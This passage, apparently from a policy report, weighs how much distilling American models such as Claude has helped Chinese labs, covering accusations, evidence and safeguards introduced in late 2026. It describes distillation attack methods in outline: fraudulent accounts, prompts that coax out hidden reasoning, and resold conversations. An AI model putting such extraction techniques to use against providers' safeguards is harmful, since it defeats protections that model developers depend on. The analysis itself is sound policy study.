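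In the same article, Anson Ho estimates how much compute distillation saves. The distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute than would otherwise be expected for their scores on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH. These savings differ too much to support a general estimate, so Ho also looks at broader comparisons. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. However, the mini models are noticeably worse at recalling facts, and OpenAI could use its own model's full probabilities.

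From this Ho guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. One of the broader comparisons measures data and the other parameters, and it isn't clear how either converts into compute. The estimated saving also excludes the compute used to train the teacher model.

The Institute for Progress expects America's compute advantage to produce a 13-month lead and estimates that distillation cuts it by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. If the lag depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, halving the lag is equivalent to cutting a 16-fold compute disadvantage to fourfold, which is a fourfold saving in compute. That agrees with Ho's guess, but the two estimates aren't independent, because both rely on DeepSeek's experiments with R1. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without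 distillation.

Lambert, writing in Interconnects, is more skeptical. He doesn't think distillation is crucial to Chinese post-training, and he doubts that anyone could easily measure its effect as a number of months. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, and working out how to use those outputs is a research problem in itself.

But ByteDance offers a little evidence that distilling rivals' models helps a company keep up. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company wouldn't distil outside models, and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. Zhang has an obvious reason to blame rivals' shortcuts for ByteDance's disappointing position, but he can also see far more of the company's experiments than outsiders can.

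### The accusations

Around the release of R1, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways to bypass its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

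| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading for reinforcement learning, censorship-safe answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others used Claude as a judge. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, shared payment methods and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

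The White House followed on 23 April with a memo from Michael Kratsios, its science adviser, about "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's claim that the resulting models "appear" to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Daily Maverick pointed out that the memo also conceded that such models don't replicate the original's full performance. The Chinese embassy called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*.

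Alibaba's alleged campaign was larger than those of the three companies Anthropic named in February. SCSP, an American think tank, lists 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. It stresses that these are Anthropic's own counts, which nobody has independently verified. ChinaTalk reports that in September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, and more than 180 million messages to five Chinese firms over five months.

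On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on Chinese companies' large-scale distillation of American models. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' AI strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the six as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies allege, for instance, that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-year. They also object that DeepSeek's well-known figure of $5.6 million for training excludes the cost of distilled data.

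The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment. Several leading Chinese labs, though, dispute that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware. On 1 August, the Communist Party's theory magazine, *Qiushi*, defended distillation as a legitimate technique that keeps AI development open.

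### Kimi K3 and Fable

In July 2026, Kratsios accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The dates make it hard to believe that K3 relied heavily on those outputs. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June before it was suspended, and for 15 days in July before K3 launched. A model of K3's size must have finished most of its training before then. Moonshot could have added some Fable answers late in post-training, and the MiniMax case suggests that a lab can change targets within a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case is compatible with Kratsios's claim, but it doesn't show what anyone gained from the distillation.

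Much of K3's ability could still come from older Claude models. The Decoder suggests distillation would explain why K3 is strong in general but weak at hacking. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. But K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had put less effort into hacking. K3 also did better than GLM-5.2 on the same tests. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says Z.ai extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models for GLM-5.3. If so, the safeguards didn't stop Z.ai from getting such material.

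### From access to benefit

Account records can show who sent requests to Claude, but not what a lab did with the answers. Many people in China also use the same routes for ordinary reasons. The "transfer stations" that resell access to Claude also serve professors, students, developers and hobbyists, according to Lawfare. Zilan Qian thinks the idea that all these accounts are distilling is probably overblown (Thorbecke, 2026, *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*). But some transfer stations sell their users' conversations as training data, so a lab could get Claude's answers without opening an account.

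Anthropic's evidence is strongest against MiniMax, because Anthropic watched the campaign before the model came out and matched its timing to MiniMax's public plans, but the size of the benefit is still a guess. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve post-training meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion. Lambert expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model. On the same assumption, those exchanges contain about 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far below the 4 billion or so used to distil R1. They might have helped with a narrow skill, but they are very little data for a model as large as V4.

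Similarities between models are weaker evidence. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but a model could learn to do this without deliberate distillation, because the web is full of text those two generated. American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines, for example, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

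Only a controlled comparison could measure the benefit properly. A lab would train two copies of the same model, one with the American outputs and one without, give both the same reinforcement learning, and test them on unseen tasks. Only the accused companies could do this with the data in dispute, and they have no reason to publish the result.

### The restrictions of late 2026

American companies have since made distillation harder. For some recent Claude models, API accounts opened since 31 August cannot alter certain parts of an earlier conversation, a restriction meant to protect the model's reasoning. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. Anthropic reported on 12 October that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less of Claude's reasoning, according to The Straits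 Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI says that its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

If distillation matters as much as the Institute for Progress thinks, Chinese models should now fall further behind. This is a messy natural experiment. Anthropic itself measured the drop, and only on its own platform, so distillers may have moved to other providers. Labs also still have the data they collected earlier. Even with the reasoning hidden, Claude's answers and tool calls remain visible, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

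The effect would take time to appear. The backward-looking gap averaged six months from January to August. Even if Chinese progress had stopped in October, that gap would not reach 13 months until around May 2027.

By then the restrictions on renting chips will also have had an effect, so a wider gap alone wouldn't show that distillation had been propping up Chinese models. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up provides a third possible cause. Some more specific comparisons could help to separate them:

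- Timing: much of the rental rule's effect will come after mid-February 2027. A slowdown before then would be somewhat better evidence for distillation, although Moonshot and others lost access to some chips sooner.
- Subject: a chip shortage should hold back Chinese models in most areas. Hidden reasoning should hurt most in mathematics, where an answer may be a single number, and less in agentic coding, where the model's actions stay visible.
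- Company: ByteDance says it doesn't distil outside models, but it does train on American chips in Southeast Asia. If it keeps pace while Moonshot and Z.ai slip, distillation is the likelier cause. If they all slip together, chips are.

ByteDance is richer than Moonshot or Z.ai, so the last comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either. An unchanged gap would be just as ambiguous, because distillation might never have mattered much, or the distillers might have got around the new defences, as Anthropic expects some to do.

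### Does a distilled model replicate the frontier?

A distilled model can match a frontier model's ability, but held-out tests are needed to show that it has, and there are reasons to expect some shortfall. Ho warns that distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks and do worse elsewhere. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model scores 9.4 points below its teacher, R1, on GPQA, so it would fail the 5-point limit in this report's definition of replication. However, that student has far fewer total parameters than R1, and a lab that distils into a model as large as Kimi K3 might lose less.

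The definition excludes distilled models because even one that passed the tests would not show that its makers could have built it without help. Still, using help doesn't prove that a lab needed it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that Chinese experts could write training data as good as what American data companies sell, and suggests that labs distil because models are cheaper and less trouble than people. If so, losing access to Claude would make Chinese labs' work slower and more expensive but wouldn't stop it. The US agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy implies much greater dependence. The next few Chinese releases will be better evidence of how much the labs depend on distillation than the number of exchanges.

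People disagree most about whether a lab that distils a rival's models can ever overtake that rival. According to a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, Zhang told ByteDance's staff that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap, and that it would be difficult to "truly surpass" the frontier that way. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this with the Soviet Union, which copied American microchips "one-for-one" and stayed in second place. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some labs distilled from Claude instead of building their own infrastructure "just to be fast". A lab that did this for years might never learn to develop new capabilities without a rival's model to copy.

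But a student model can surpass its teacher. Lambert points out that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of that to good distillation from Opus inside the company. A lab could also train a model on coding outputs from one American model and mathematics outputs from another, and so beat the first at mathematics and the second at coding. If distillation saves compute, the lab can use what it saves for its own reinforcement learning and research. Ho also thinks catching up makes it easier to leap ahead later.

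To lead, though, the lab would still have to go beyond the models it distilled. Some researchers at Chinese labs worry that this will get harder if AI starts to build its own successors, because building them may take sophisticated infrastructure that labs relying on distillation never developed. ByteDance can afford to prepare for that because its other businesses bring in enough money for it to offer weaker models for a while, which Moonshot and Z.ai are less able to do.
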